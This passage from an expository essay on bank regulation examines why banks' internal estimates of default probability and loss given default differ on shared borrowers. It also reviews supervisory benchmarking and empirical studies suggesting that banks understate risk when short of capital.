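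The PD result could partly reflect a weak test. The smallest of the three significant effects was 0.33 percentage points, almost as large as the median PD. A bank that reported half the usual PD would be only about 0.18 points low on a typical loan, which the regression might easily miss. Firestone and Rezende therefore repeated the regression with the logarithm of PD, which makes halving a large shift for every loan. They still found that only a few banks differed systematically.

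Firestone and Rezende suggest several reasons why LGD should be different from PD. Every loan gives a bank some information about PD, but only defaulted loans give it information about LGD. Rating agencies publish default rates that banks can use to check their PDs, but until shortly before the study they offered little for LGD. The US rules also defined default more clearly than loss. A bank has to decide which interest rate to use for discounting later recoveries, and whether to include defaulted loans of less than $50,000, which usually have high loss rates. It also decides how quickly to classify a loan as troubled. A bank that does so early will include more loans that are eventually repaid in full, which lowers its average LGD. Firestone and Rezende note that all of these choices can be legitimate under the rules.

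A more basic difficulty with LGD is that the amount a bank recovers after a default depends partly on the bank, whereas the default itself depends mainly on the company. A bank with a skilled team for troubled loans may lose less on the same loan. True risk would then differ between banks even on a shared case, so it wouldn't cancel out when their estimates are compared.

To see whether the banks believed their own figures, Firestone and Rezende looked at how much of each loan a bank held. Where a bank's LGD was one percentage point higher, its share of the loan was 2.62 points smaller on average, as we would expect if banks avoided loans on which they expected to lose more. But a low LGD also reduces the capital a bank needs for a loan, which is a reason to hold more of it even if the bank doesn't believe the figure. Banks may also have chosen low LGDs for their largest loans because they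 gain most from them there. And even banks that believed their figures could have been too optimistic.

Two features of the data may have made the banks look more alike than they were. Each bank reported only on loans it held at the time, so the sample leaves out loans that a bank had declined or sold because it thought them too risky. Supervisors also had not yet approved the nine banks' models for setting capital requirements, so a low estimate did not yet reduce the capital a bank had to hold. A more direct test for leniency would compare each bank's estimates on shared loans with its need for capital.

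### Shared trading portfolios

Trading positions are easier to copy than loans, since a supervisor can specify a set of shares, bonds and derivatives exactly and give every bank the same portfolio. The Basel Committee published a first exercise of this kind in January 2013, with 15 banks. The second, in June, had 17 banks from nine jurisdictions and included more complex products. The main measure was ten-day value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has only a 1% chance of exceeding over ten days, according to the bank's model.

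In the second exercise, the Basel Committee calculated the capital each bank would need for the broadest portfolio, which combined all the others apart from some hedged securitisations. The results ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, with a standard deviation of 26% of the mean. Banks often disagreed more about single positions than about broad portfolios, where idiosyncratic differences mattered less.

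Supervisors affected these figures, because they multiply the result of a bank's VaR model by at least 3 and can require a higher multiplier. In the first exercise, setting every multiplier to 3 reduced the standard deviation from 31% of the mean to 23%. In the second, it raised the standard deviation for the broadest portfolio from 26% of the mean to 30%. Banks with lower model results in the second exercise must therefore have tended to have higher multipliers, whether by design or by chance, which hid some of the differences between the models.

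The Committee also recalculated each bank's VaR using the same length of historical data, the same method of scaling from one day to ten, and the same method of finding the cutoff for the worst 1% of outcomes. This removed about a third of the dispersion. The rest came from the banks' profit-and-loss histories, in which they had calculated different gains and losses for the same positions on the same past days.

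The Committee did not try to judge whether any bank's choices were correct, so the dispersion it removed may include leniency as well as differences in method.

### How far analysts disagree with nothing at stake

To interpret a spread among banks' risk estimates, a supervisor needs to know how much analysts disagree when none of them gains from a low answer. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an example from industrial safety, the European ASSURANCE project, in which seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and Britain's safety regulator, and had no evident reason to want a low result. They had the same documents and could question the plant's staff during a site visit.

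Six of the seven teams estimated how often each accident in a set would happen, and the seventh counted the independent failures each accident would require. The six broadly agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, much as banks agree on the ranking of borrowers, but their frequency estimates differed by factors of up to about 25,000.

Some of this disagreement arose because teams had made different assumptions about the plant. They had assumed different lengths of pipe, for example, and some had ignored that a pipe was in use for only a few hours a year. The project therefore gave every team the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and asked them to recalculate. The table gives the highest estimated frequency divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

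| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement over the pipes disappeared, but the disagreement over the truck's tank grew because one team's new figure was more than 600 times its old one. Using the same assumptions can therefore reveal a disagreement that different assumptions had hidden.

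The estimates for the truck unloading arm show how much a defensible choice can change the result. One team divided the accident into four causes: mechanical rupture, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team had to guess the other three. Those guesses made up most of its total, which was 14,000 times higher than the lowest estimate. It is hard to call the team careless for including causes that could really happen, or the other teams lenient for relying on the available data.

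Lauridsen and colleagues found other causes that a bank supervisor would recognise. Teams used different databases, or took different figures from the same one. They also defined terms differently. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once, others that the outer concrete wall held it in, and one that 40% of the roof broke. When a pressurised tank ruptured, one team put the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people at 570 metres, and another put it at 3,800 metres. A planner deciding how far to keep housing from the plant would reach very different answers depending on which team's figure they used.

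We can also use the published frequencies to answer Firestone and Rezende's question of whether some teams were consistently high or low. All six teams gave figures for eight of the accidents under common assumptions. Averaged on a log scale, the highest team's frequencies were about 8 times the group average and the lowest team's were about a quarter of it, a ratio of roughly 30. Without the truck unloading arm, the ratio is still about 16. So a consistent difference between analysts, which might look like leniency at a bank, can arise from method alone.

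The size of this gap doesn't carry over to banks. Accident frequencies can span many orders of magnitude, while loss given default (LGD) normally lies between 0 and 100%, and banks have much more data on defaults than engineers have on burst tanks. The nearest equivalent in banking is probably a low-default portfolio, where experts have to use their judgment because data are missing.

Researchers have found similar disagreement outside safety engineering. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave independent teams the same dataset and the same question, and Menkveld and colleagues did the same with financial data in *Nonstandard Errors*. In both studies, teams reached noticeably different results because they analysed the data differently. Analysts may not realise how much their choices affect their results. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of engineering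 systems, in which each team gave its own estimate a margin of error much narrower than the range of estimates across teams.

Prescribed methods reduce the disagreement. *Benchmark risk analysis models* compared five sets of tools on an invented plant in the Netherlands, where official handbooks describe how to do the calculation. The results differed by a factor of about ten, much less than in earlier exercises, and differed most where the method was least well described. The study concluded that further improvement would be difficult unless the handbooks became legally binding. European bank supervisors cannot make a method binding in this way, because Article 78 has a rule against standardisation.

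### Where the exercise can mislead

The shared cases may not resemble what a bank holds, as the EBA warned about its own 2013 results. In the second trading-book exercise, for example, ten banks also valued seven portfolios of hedged securitisations, for which the rules set a minimum capital charge. The minimum applied in only 4 of 68 test results, but four of the ten banks said that it applied to their real holdings and so determined their actual requirement.

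Banks also know that supervisors will compare their answers, and may change their figures for the exercise. They have limited room to do this with a real borrower, because they already use a probability of default for that borrower when they calculate their capital. In 2013 the EBA asked for both the hypothetical risk weights and the ones banks actually applied to the shared borrowers, so a bank that changed its figures risked an obvious mismatch between the two. For an invented trading portfolio, there are no existing figures to compare. A bank might also take more care over the famous companies on every list than over the thousands of customers that no other bank rates.

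The exercise can't detect leniency that all the banks share, because the benchmark comes from the banks. Safety engineers can sometimes avoid this by choosing a case with a known answer. According to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*, 21 groups modelled ammonia releases between 2021 and 2024 that researchers had measured in field trials decades earlier. Comparing the groups' estimates with such measurements can show that every group's estimates were too low. For bank loans, the equivalent is to compare the banks' estimates with a record of defaults.

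Repeating the exercise may also change what it measures. After the 2013 study, the Basel Committee reported that supervisors and banks were already using each bank's relative position to improve consistency. A bank that learns its estimates are far below the median may raise them, but a bank above the median has a reason to lower its estimates. Both changes reduce dispersion, but lowering a sound estimate may make it worse.

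## Deciding which modelling choices are defensible

When a bank's estimate for a shared borrower is unusually low, the supervisor has to examine how the bank produced it. The most detailed public account of such examinations is the European Central Bank's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, inspected models at 65 of them with national supervisors. The inspectors found that banks carried out the same modelling steps in many different ways. Some of these methods broke the rules and others didn't, but each could change an estimate even if the loans stayed the same.

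### Choices that change the PD

A bank that counts borrowers as in default sooner records more defaults, which raises its PD. As Firestone and Rezende noted, its LGD is also lower. The two effects don't cancel out in the capital formula. Suppose two banks each lend to 1,000 similar large companies. Each year, 20 of each bank's borrowers fail, and the bank loses half of what they owe. Bank 1 counts only those 20 as defaults. Bank 2 also counts another 20 that miss payments but later repay everything.

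| Definition | PD | LGD | Expected loss | Risk weight (2.5-year loan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1, late | 2% | 50% | 1% | 127.6% |
| Bank 2, early | 4% | 25% | 1% | 77.5% |

Both banks expect the same loss, yet Bank 2's risk weight is 39% lower, because the formula is proportional to LGD but rises more slowly with PD. (Bank 2 will also have more loans in default, which carry their own charges.) Either definition could be defensible if the rules allow it and the bank uses it for both inputs. A bank that took its PD from the late definition and its LGD from the early one would report a PD of 2% and an LGD of 25%, which together imply half the true expected loss. The EU's common definition of default has narrowed this choice, but similar choices remain. In *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026), the EBA noted that banks could gain by grouping a customer's contracts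 one way for PD and another way for estimating further drawings.

The length of the data history can matter even more. In a hypothetical example from the ECB, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005–2017 but only 0.8% over 2013–2017, because the shorter period leaves out the financial crisis. Both periods meet the rules' five-year minimum, but the rules also require the history to reflect the likely range of default rates, including bad years. A bank could justify a short history by showing that its earlier borrowers were of a different kind, though it would still need to account for a recession another way.

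Weighting has a smaller effect. In another ECB example, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The simple average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%. Dividing all defaults by all borrowers gives 2.7%, because the large recent years count for more. The same method would raise the estimate for a bank that had grown while its default rate was rising. The EU rules call for the simple average, but a bank may give recent years more weight for retail loans if this improves prediction. In the ECB's review of models for retail and small-business loans, 20% of the models weighted years by the number of observations.

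Ratings can follow the economic cycle or average over it. Suppose borrowers default at a rate of 1% in good years and 3% in bad ones. In a good year, a bank whose ratings follow the cycle reports a PD near 1%, while a bank that averages reports 2%. In a bad year, the first bank reports the higher PD. A supervisor who compared them only in a good year might mistake the first bank's method for leniency. To justify its approach, a bank should keep to it through the cycle and calibrate its PDs to match it. The ECB found that only 39% of banks had checked this match in their models for low-default portfolios.

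The EBA reports that default rates on most retail loans have risen since 2022, and that in some cases PDs have risen less. A lag is expected because PDs are based on long-run averages, which respond slowly, but the EBA says the estimates may also have become less conservative.

The number of rating grades also affects capital. If half of a bank's corporate borrowers have a PD of 0.5% and half have 1.5%, a single grade at 1.0% gives a risk weight of 92.3% (with an LGD of 45%). Two grades give an average risk weight of 87.6%, although the average PD is the same, because risk weights rise faster with PD when PD is low. Finer grades are justified if borrowers in different grades default at different rates. For most of the retail and small-business models, banks had not tested this or had tested it inadequately.

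An expert can also override the model's rating. An upgrade lowers the PD and a downgrade raises it. The expert should have information that the model lacks, such as the loss of a major customer, and should record it at the time. If upgraded borrowers default as often as the model originally predicted, the upgrades were too generous. Low-default portfolios rarely have enough defaults for this test, so a supervisor may have to ask why upgrades outnumber downgrades. For these portfolios, 35% of banks had no dedicated system for monitoring overrides, and 53% had set no limit on how often staff could make them.

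### Choices that change the LGD

Recovering money from a defaulted borrower can take years, so a bank's data always include unfinished cases. Suppose a bank has 100 defaulted loans of equal size. It has closed 60 of them with an average loss of 20%, and has so far recovered 30% of what it is owed on the other 40.

| Treatment of the 40 open cases | Average LGD |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20% |
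| Project a final recovery of 60% | 28% |
| Assume no further recovery | 40% |

Leaving out open cases lowers the LGD estimate if the easy cases close first, as they do here. EU rules require banks to use all defaults, but the ECB found that 32% of banks in its retail and small-business review did not explicitly consider unfinished cases. Another 21.5% assumed no further recoveries, and 46.5% projected them. A projection is defensible if older cases that stayed open equally long went on to recover about as much as the bank projects. Banks also treated cases as closed at different times, from 3 to 15 years after default. Slow courts can justify a long period, but the bank then has few old cases from which to estimate late recoveries.

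Money recovered later is worth less today, so banks discount it. A higher discount rate raises the LGD. In the ECB's example, a bank recovers, over four years, 35 of the 100 it is owed. Its LGD is 69.5% at a discount rate of 5.5% and 66.7% at 2%. The EBA's guidelines now prescribe a rate, generally the three-month interbank rate plus five percentage points.

The rules require a higher loss given default whenever losses in a downturn would exceed the long-run average. The adjustment can therefore only raise the estimate, and the bank's choices determine by how much. The ECB found that 41% of models used losses from a chosen downturn, 26% stressed components such as collateral values, and 11% made no adjustment. Banks chose different downturn periods even for the same country and type of loan.

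The EBA asks banks to compare their downturn LGD estimate with a reference value, the average LGD of the two years with the highest losses. If yearly LGDs were 25%, 28%, 44%, 40% and 33%, the long-run average would be 34% and the reference value 42%. A bank below the reference value could argue that its lending has changed since those years, for example because it now requires more collateral. At the end of 2022, the downturn component for mortgages ranged from zero to 81.8% of LGD across banks, with a median of 15.1% (EBA data). Some of that range must reflect differences between national property markets, so a small adjustment alone is weak evidence of leniency.

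### The margin of conservatism

After making these choices, a bank should correct any known bias to reach its best estimate, then add a margin of conservatism for the uncertainty that remains. The EBA divides this margin into three categories. Category A covers flaws in data or method, B covers changes in the bank's processes or the outside environment, and C covers general estimation error, which comes from having a limited sample.

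Category C shows how much room for judgment remains. If 10 out of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, the best estimate of PD is 1.0%. Assuming defaults are independent, a bank that adds a margin to reach the upper end of a one-sided 75% confidence range would report about 1.2%, while a bank that used 90% would report about 1.4%. The EBA finds that banks' approaches to this category vary widely, which makes their results hard to compare. It also says the methods can be too cautious for low-default portfolios.

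Reporting the margin separately from the best estimate helps explain why banks' estimates differ, because the supervisor can check each part against different evidence. Suppose two banks report PDs of 1.2% and 1.0% for similar borrowers. If both have a best estimate of 1.0% and the first has added a 20% margin for poor data, they agree about the risk, and the supervisor can check whether the first bank's data are worse. If the best estimates differ, the supervisor should compare them with realised defaults.

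Many banks did not separate the margin from their modelling assumptions when the ECB inspected them. Only about 40% of retail and small-business PD models had an explicit margin, while for about 50% the bank said that its cautious assumptions already included one. For low-default portfolios, the figures were 23% and 57%. An implicit margin is hard to verify because the bank can point to any cautious assumption without giving an amount to check.

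Margins may also account for some of the dispersion in PD. A supervisor could test this by removing every bank's margin and measuring the spread again. The result depends on the measure used, because the standard deviation may fall while the standard deviation divided by the average PD stays the same.

This can happen because removing margins also lowers the average. Suppose three banks all add a margin of 16%:

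| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Standard deviation | Divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD with margin | 1.16% | 1.74% | 2.32% | 0.58 points | 33% |
| PD without margin | 1.00% | 1.50% | 2.00% | 0.50 points | 33% |

The standard deviation falls by 14%, but Bank 3's PD is still twice Bank 1's. The margin only widened the gaps between the banks' PDs and left their ratios unchanged. In the log equation, it adds the same amount to every bank's estimate, so it cancels out when banks are compared. Dividing the standard deviation by the average therefore gives a better guide to why banks disagree.

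Real margins are less uniform. In the EBA's data for the end of 2022, they ranged from zero to 38% of PD for corporate loans among the 30 banks that reported them, and another 21 banks gave no figure. But even varied margins may have little effect on dispersion. Among advanced banks, the standard deviation of corporate PDs is about 40% of the average. If margins varied by 10% independently of the best estimates, removing them would reduce this only to about 39%, because the variances of independent causes add. If banks with low best estimates tended to add larger margins, removing the margins could increase the dispersion. On these assumptions, most of the dispersion in PD comes from the best estimates, which reflect the banks' borrowers and the earlier choices about history, ratings and calibration.

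### How supervisors narrowed the range

Three international and European efforts to reduce these differences date from 2016. That April, the Basel Committee published a second study of differences in credit risk estimates, covering retail and small-business loans, as well as exposure at default for all types of borrower. It found differences in how banks independently checked their own models and described sound practices for doing so.

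The EBA had set out its "roadmap" in February. The roadmap led to the common rules on the definition of default and to guidelines on PD, LGD, downturns and collateral, most of which have applied since January 2022. Banks took longer than planned to redevelop their models, and supervisors took longer than planned to approve them. According to the EBA, some portfolios were not due to comply fully until 2026.

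The ECB's Targeted Review was the largest of the three. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations and recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them high-severity. If a choice seemed reasonable but the bank had explained it poorly, the ECB required the bank to analyse, justify or document it. If there was too little evidence that a choice complied with the rules, the bank had to change or explain it. If a choice clearly breached the rules, the bank had to change it. Where the rules left banks free to design their own approach, the ECB more often asked for justification than for a different method.

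The ECB estimated that the review would raise RWA for the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion, and said that banks held more risk than they had previously estimated (ECB, 2021). The 12% does not measure leniency, because it combines approved model changes with "limitations", temporary restrictions that the ECB imposed mainly to prevent understated capital. These limitations would raise the total even if honest errors were equally common in both directions. Some also reflected uncertainty. Where inspectors had general doubts about an LGD model for a low-default portfolio, the ECB could require an LGD at least as high as the value set for foundation banks. Some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or because the rules had been unclear. The median increase per investigation was 10% and the average was 26%, so a few models must have had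 very large increases.

By 2025, dispersion in PD had fallen for companies, for banks and other institutions, and for retail loans secured on property. The EBA used the same group of banks throughout each comparison, so banks entering or leaving the sample did not cause the fall. For companies, the fall was at the extremes, as we would expect if supervisors had mainly corrected outliers.

Dispersion in loss given default (LGD) was flat or fell only slightly. The ECB had expected a considerable reduction for large companies and financial institutions, but its simulation of the limitations it placed on banks' models held everything else constant. Many of those limitations were floors, which automatically bring low estimates closer together. Actual LGDs also depend on collateral and national insolvency law, which common modelling rules don't change. The final Basel III standard went further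 and removed banks' option to estimate their own LGD for large companies and financial institutions.

Banks also estimate PDs for their accounts, under less prescriptive rules that omit the regulatory margins and floors. Relative to their average, these accounting PDs varied more than the regulatory ones in eight of the nine categories that the EBA compared. For corporate loans at advanced banks, the variation was 74% of the average for accounting PDs and 40% for regulatory PDs. This suggests that the regulatory rules reduce variation, but accounting PDs also respond more to current economic conditions, which would make them vary more anyway.

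### What makes a choice defensible

A supervisor who approves each choice separately can end up accepting an estimate that is far too low. If six choices each lower an estimate by 10%, together they lower it by 47%, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. A competent analyst with no stake might make any one of these choices, but would seldom choose the lower option all six times. If the choices were independent and equally likely to go either way, this would happen once in 64 cases. Among 65 banks, we would therefore expect about one to show this pattern by chance, and choices that depend on the same data are not independent. The pattern is a reason to investigate, but not proof of leniency.

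It helps to know whether the bank gave its reason for a choice before it saw the effect on capital. A bank might decide, for example, to use data from every year since it adopted its current lending policy. If it instead tries several periods and then explains why the one with the lowest PD is best, the explanation is worth much less. The supervisor can check dated model documents and ask for the alternatives the bank rejected. An early date alone isn't enough, because experienced modellers can often guess which option will give a low figure.

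The bank should also apply the same reason wherever it is relevant. If it leaves out the years 2008 to 2010 for mortgages because lending standards have changed, it should explain why it keeps the unusually good years just before, when the same old standards applied. A bank may need different methods for credit cards and shipping loans, but it should choose them based on the loans or the data, not on which method gives the lower risk estimate.

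Evidence matters most where a bank has enough data to test its method. A bank with thousands of past defaults should be able to show that its method predicts new ones. For a portfolio with few defaults, a bank may only be able to show that other reasonable methods give similar results or, if they don't, add a larger margin to its estimate.

The hardest condition for a self-serving bank to meet is keeping a modelling choice when it raises the risk estimate. A bank whose ratings follow the cycle should accept higher PDs in a recession, and one that gives recent years more weight should continue to do so when those years are bad. Switching methods at that point would suggest that the bank had chosen its method for the result. However, the supervisor may wait years for a chance to check this. A sincere optimist could also meet all of these conditions while relying on evidence that is too favourable,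 so the conditions are better at detecting opportunism than honest error.

### When every bank makes the same error

*ECB's large-scale review boosts reliability and comparability of banks' internal models* (2021), an announcement carried by Malta's financial regulator, says the Targeted Review aimed for models to "provide different outcomes only when the underlying risks are different". Taken literally, this would rule out defensible differences in method, which Article 78 is meant to protect.

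One reason to protect differences in method is that a shared method can make everyone wrong in the same way. Suppose 36 banks use separate methods, each with a typical error of 30% in either direction. If the errors are independent, the average of the 36 estimates will typically be off by about 5% (30% divided by the square root of 36). If all 36 banks use one method with the same typical error, the average will typically be off by about 30%, and so will each bank's estimate. Because the estimates would agree closely, comparing each bank with its peers would not reveal the error.

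The EBA's 2026 proposals for simpler rules raise the issue again, since they include a more standardised category C margin and optional standard methods for downturn LGD. EBF, the federation of European banks, replied that several of the proposals could make estimates more conservative without capturing risk better. AFME (2026), an association of financial firms, argued that too much conservatism could discourage banks from measuring risk closely. Both groups represent firms that would benefit from lower capital requirements, but a common value that is too cautious is still an error. Making a method optional could also let each bank adopt it only where it lowers the bank's capital requirement.

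Banks that choose their own methods don't necessarily make independent errors. In the ECB's review, 66% of retail and small-business PD models used only data from after 2006, mostly because banks had begun storing data for the Basel II rules. If banks choose methods because they give low results, their errors will also tend in the same direction. The case for harmonisation is strongest for conventions such as how to average yearly default rates, where a difference between banks doesn't reflect a difference in their borrowers. It is weaker for recoveries, because banks may hold different collateral and collect debts differently. Supervisors who impose a common value need to check it against realised losses.

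## Testing whether estimates fall when the incentive is stronger

A bank can defend each of its modelling choices and still have picked them because they give low figures. One test is whether its estimates fall when it is short of capital, because the stronger incentive should make the bank more lenient but should not change the results of a defensible method. Economists have looked for this pattern in loans, whole balance sheets and trading books. Most found it, but a large study from June 2026 did not.

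### Holding the borrower and the bank constant

Suppose several banks rate the same borrowers over several years. The test is a regression:

log PDᵢⱼₜ = αⱼₜ + μᵢ + β × Cᵢₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

PDᵢⱼₜ is bank i's estimate for borrower j at time t, Cᵢₜ is the bank's capital ratio, and εᵢⱼₜ is noise. The borrower-by-time effect αⱼₜ works like Firestone and Rezende's loan effect, but with a separate constant for every period, so it removes the borrower's true risk even when that risk changes. The bank effect μᵢ is a constant for each bank that removes any permanent difference between its PDs and its peers'. If β is positive, a bank's PDs fall relative to its peers' when its capital falls.

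For example, two banks rate the same company in each of two years. Bank 1's capital ratio drops from 12% in the first year to 10% in the second, while Bank 2's stays at 12%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1's PD | 0.80% | 0.96% | +20% |
| Bank 2's PD | 1.00% | 1.50% | +50% |
| Bank 1's PD divided by Bank 2's | 0.80 | 0.64 | −20% |

Bank 1 raised its PD by much less than Bank 2 did, so its increase doesn't look cautious. The borrower-by-time effect removes the deterioration that both banks saw, and the bank effect removes the 20% gap that already existed in year 1. The remaining difference is a further 20% fall in Bank 1's PD relative to Bank 2's, as Bank 1 lost two points of capital.

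A new model in year 2 could also have caused the fall, and β does not measure leniency that never changes. Both limits apply to any comparison of strong and weak incentives.

### US banks and their shared loans

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, applied this idea to large syndicated loans in the United States. Supervisors collect data on these loans through the Shared National Credit program, and since 2009 the largest banks have had to report their own risk estimates every quarter. The sample covers 15 banks, 14,870 loans and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013.

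Plosser and Santos subtracted the median PD that banks reported for the same loan in the same quarter from each bank's PD, instead of using a borrower-by-time effect. They then compared these deviations with each bank's Tier 1 ratio.

| Comparison | Change in PD when the Tier 1 ratio is one point lower |
|---|---|
| Individual loans | −0.073 percentage points |
| Each bank's whole portfolio of these loans | −0.075 |
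| Whole portfolio, with bank effects | −0.046 |

Adding bank effects removes about 40% of the relationship. That part reflects lasting differences between banks, which could be in method, attitude to risk or leniency. The remaining 0.046 comes from changes within banks over time and is still statistically significant.

These figures may be too low because a typical loan had only two reporting banks. The median of two estimates lies halfway between them, so each bank's deviation from the median is half the gap between the two estimates.

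The study's best-known result is that average PDs differed by as much as 1 percentage point between banks with low and high capital, but capital accounts for only part of that difference. Plosser and Santos also measured how far each bank's Tier 1 ratio was from the level they would expect given its size, profitability and debt. This gap ranged over about ten points. In their regression, a ten-point difference in the gap accounts for 0.73 percentage points of PD, or 0.44 with bank effects included.

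On a three-year loan with an LGD of 35%, lowering the PD from 1.5% to 0.5% reduces the risk weight by a third, from 87% to 59%. A more ordinary change has a much smaller effect. If a bank's Tier 1 ratio falls by 2.4 percentage points, one standard deviation in the sample, the estimate with bank effects implies a PD 0.11 percentage points lower. Starting from a PD of 1.5%, that reduces the risk weight from 87% to 85%.

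LGD estimates showed no significant relationship with capital. Plosser and Santos suggest this is because a bank has more data to choose from when it models PD, and because a low LGD is easier to notice. They calculate that a bank would have to cut LGD from 36% to 12% to match the effect of cutting PD from 1.5% to 0.5%. That is true for expected loss, but required capital is proportional to LGD, so cutting LGD to about 24% would save as much capital as the PD cut. The test also would not detect a bank that always kept its LGD estimates low.

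The relationship between a bank's capital and its PD estimates was about twice as strong for loans to private companies as for loans to public ones. This is consistent with leniency, because public companies usually have agency ratings and published accounts that limit a bank's discretion. The relationship was also stronger for loans that made up a larger part of the bank's portfolio, where a low PD saves more capital.

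Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations:

- **Reverse causation.** A low PD reduces RWA and so raises the capital ratio. This would link low PDs to high capital, the opposite of what they found.
- **Learning from losses.** A bank that loses money and realises its loans are riskier should raise its PDs as its capital falls, which also has the wrong sign.
- **Attitude to risk.** A bold bank may hold little capital and sincerely see little risk. Bank effects remove this if the attitude is constant.
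- **Selective lending.** A bank with little capital may keep only the loans it considers safer than other banks do. Banks that joined fewer loans did report lower PDs, but controlling for this left the effect of capital almost unchanged. The effect was also larger among banks that had just arranged a loan, which have other reasons to take part.

They also looked at the interest rates banks charged. A bank that privately believes a borrower is riskier than it reports should set the rate according to that belief rather than the reported PD. For each of eight banks with enough loans, they estimated how closely the interest margin on new loans followed the bank's PD and other loan features. Where capital was one point lower relative to the expected level, the margin per point of PD was 12 to 23 basis points higher, and the regression explained about 3 percentage points less of the variation in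 margins.

A high margin per point of PD doesn't prove that a bank disbelieved its own figure, since an optimistic bank that charges the market rate will have one too. The weaker fit between PDs and prices is better evidence, because a bank that sincerely lowered every PD by the same proportion would still have PDs that track its prices. However, this result comes from eight banks, with between 61 and 1,695 loans each, and is significant only at the 10% level. When Plosser and Santos regrouped the loans into ten samples of similar size, the fit was still weaker where capital was low, but most of the differences in margin were no longer significant.

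Some banks in the sample were still running their models alongside the old rules, so their PDs did not yet affect their capital requirements. In a later presentation, Plosser and Santos reported that the results hold even when only these banks are examined. They argue that a bank has reason to build a favourable model before approval. That is plausible, but the finding still weakens the case for incentives, because the pattern appears even where a low PD brought no immediate benefit.

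### German loans inside and outside the models

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses a more direct change in incentive. When Germany introduced the IRB approach in 2007, banks moved their loan portfolios to it in stages over several years, as supervisors approved each model. In the meantime, a bank had to estimate PDs for all these portfolios, but the PDs affected its capital requirement only in portfolios whose models had been approved.

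A company might therefore borrow from one bank whose PD counted and another whose PD didn't. The regression was:

log PDᵢⱼₜ = αⱼₜ + μᵢₜ + δ × IRBᵢⱼₜ + controls + εᵢⱼₜ

IRBᵢⱼₜ is 1 if the PD affected capital and 0 if it didn't. The bank effect now has a time subscript, so it removes everything specific to a bank in a given year, including its capital, management and general optimism. This is possible because the same bank had some loans whose PDs affected capital and some whose PDs didn't. The controls cover the loan's size, its collateral and whether the bank was the company's main lender.

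Across 45 banks between 2008 and 2012, estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were 22% to 29% lower where they counted toward capital requirements. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting for this difference would raise the capital requirement from 5.2% of an unsecured loan to between 5.9% and 6.1%.

The estimates for German loans can also be compared with actual defaults. In the approved portfolios, actual default rates exceeded the average PD in all five years. In the portfolios awaiting approval, the two were close in 2008 and PDs were slightly too high afterwards. The recession affected both groups, so it can't easily explain why PDs were too low in the approved portfolios. Banks also charged higher interest rates on loans in the approved portfolios, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests that they knew these loans were no safer.

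Within the approved portfolios, banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company in the same year. This agrees with the US result, but the comparison can't include a bank-by-year effect, because that effect would also absorb the bank's capital.

Banks understated risk by the largest factor for the loans they rated safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the average reported PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted, almost nine times as many. In the quarter with the highest PDs, the default rate was only 1.2 times the reported PD. Sorting loans by reported PD exaggerates this contrast, because a PD that is too low by chance is more likely to land in the lowest group. But chance alone would also make PDs too high in the top group, and they were too low there as well. Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have added €34.7 billion,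 or 76%, to the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans.

They read the concentration among safe borrowers as a sign of incentives, because risk weights rise fastest when PD is low. Plosser and Santos used the same risk-weight curve to predict the reverse, arguing that a bank must cut a high PD further to save the same capital, and they found larger understatement on risky loans. The two findings are compatible because one study measured proportions and the other percentage points. For example, a bank that cut every PD by 20% would lower the PDs of its risky loans by more percentage points. But neither pattern is strong evidence of motive if the curve can explain either one.

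However, when the same bank's loan to the same company moved into an approved portfolio, its PD did not change significantly. This comparison is close to the ideal experiment, in which only the incentive changes. The understatement was concentrated in newer loans. PDs on loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs on loans made in the year before it, and 2010 defaults by about 1 point more.

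Behn and colleagues suggest that the reform changed how staff used the models, and conclude that banks did not simply lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers. A loan officer who hears that a company is losing a key manager can leave this out of the rating, and the approved model will give a lower probability of default without anyone altering it. A supervisor would not detect this by examining only the model's design.

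### Whole banks and trading books

A broader but less precise approach is to compare a bank's average risk weight before and after approval. Mariathasan and Merrouche did this in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2013) for 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After approval, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5%. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21%.

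The banks did not rate the same borrowers, so the comparison does not hold true risk constant. Mariathasan and Merrouche set out four possible reasons for the fall. Banks might have moved into safer assets, measured risk more accurately, used models with unintentional flaws, or manipulated their risk weights. They couldn't rule any of these out completely, but argued that only manipulation fitted all their results.

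The fall was concentrated among banks with less capital. The main definition of a weakly capitalised bank is broad, since it includes every bank with capital below the average plus one standard deviation, but the result also held when the cutoff was the average. Weakly capitalised banks with approved models even reported falling risk before they failed or needed a rescue, while banks without approved models reported rising risk.

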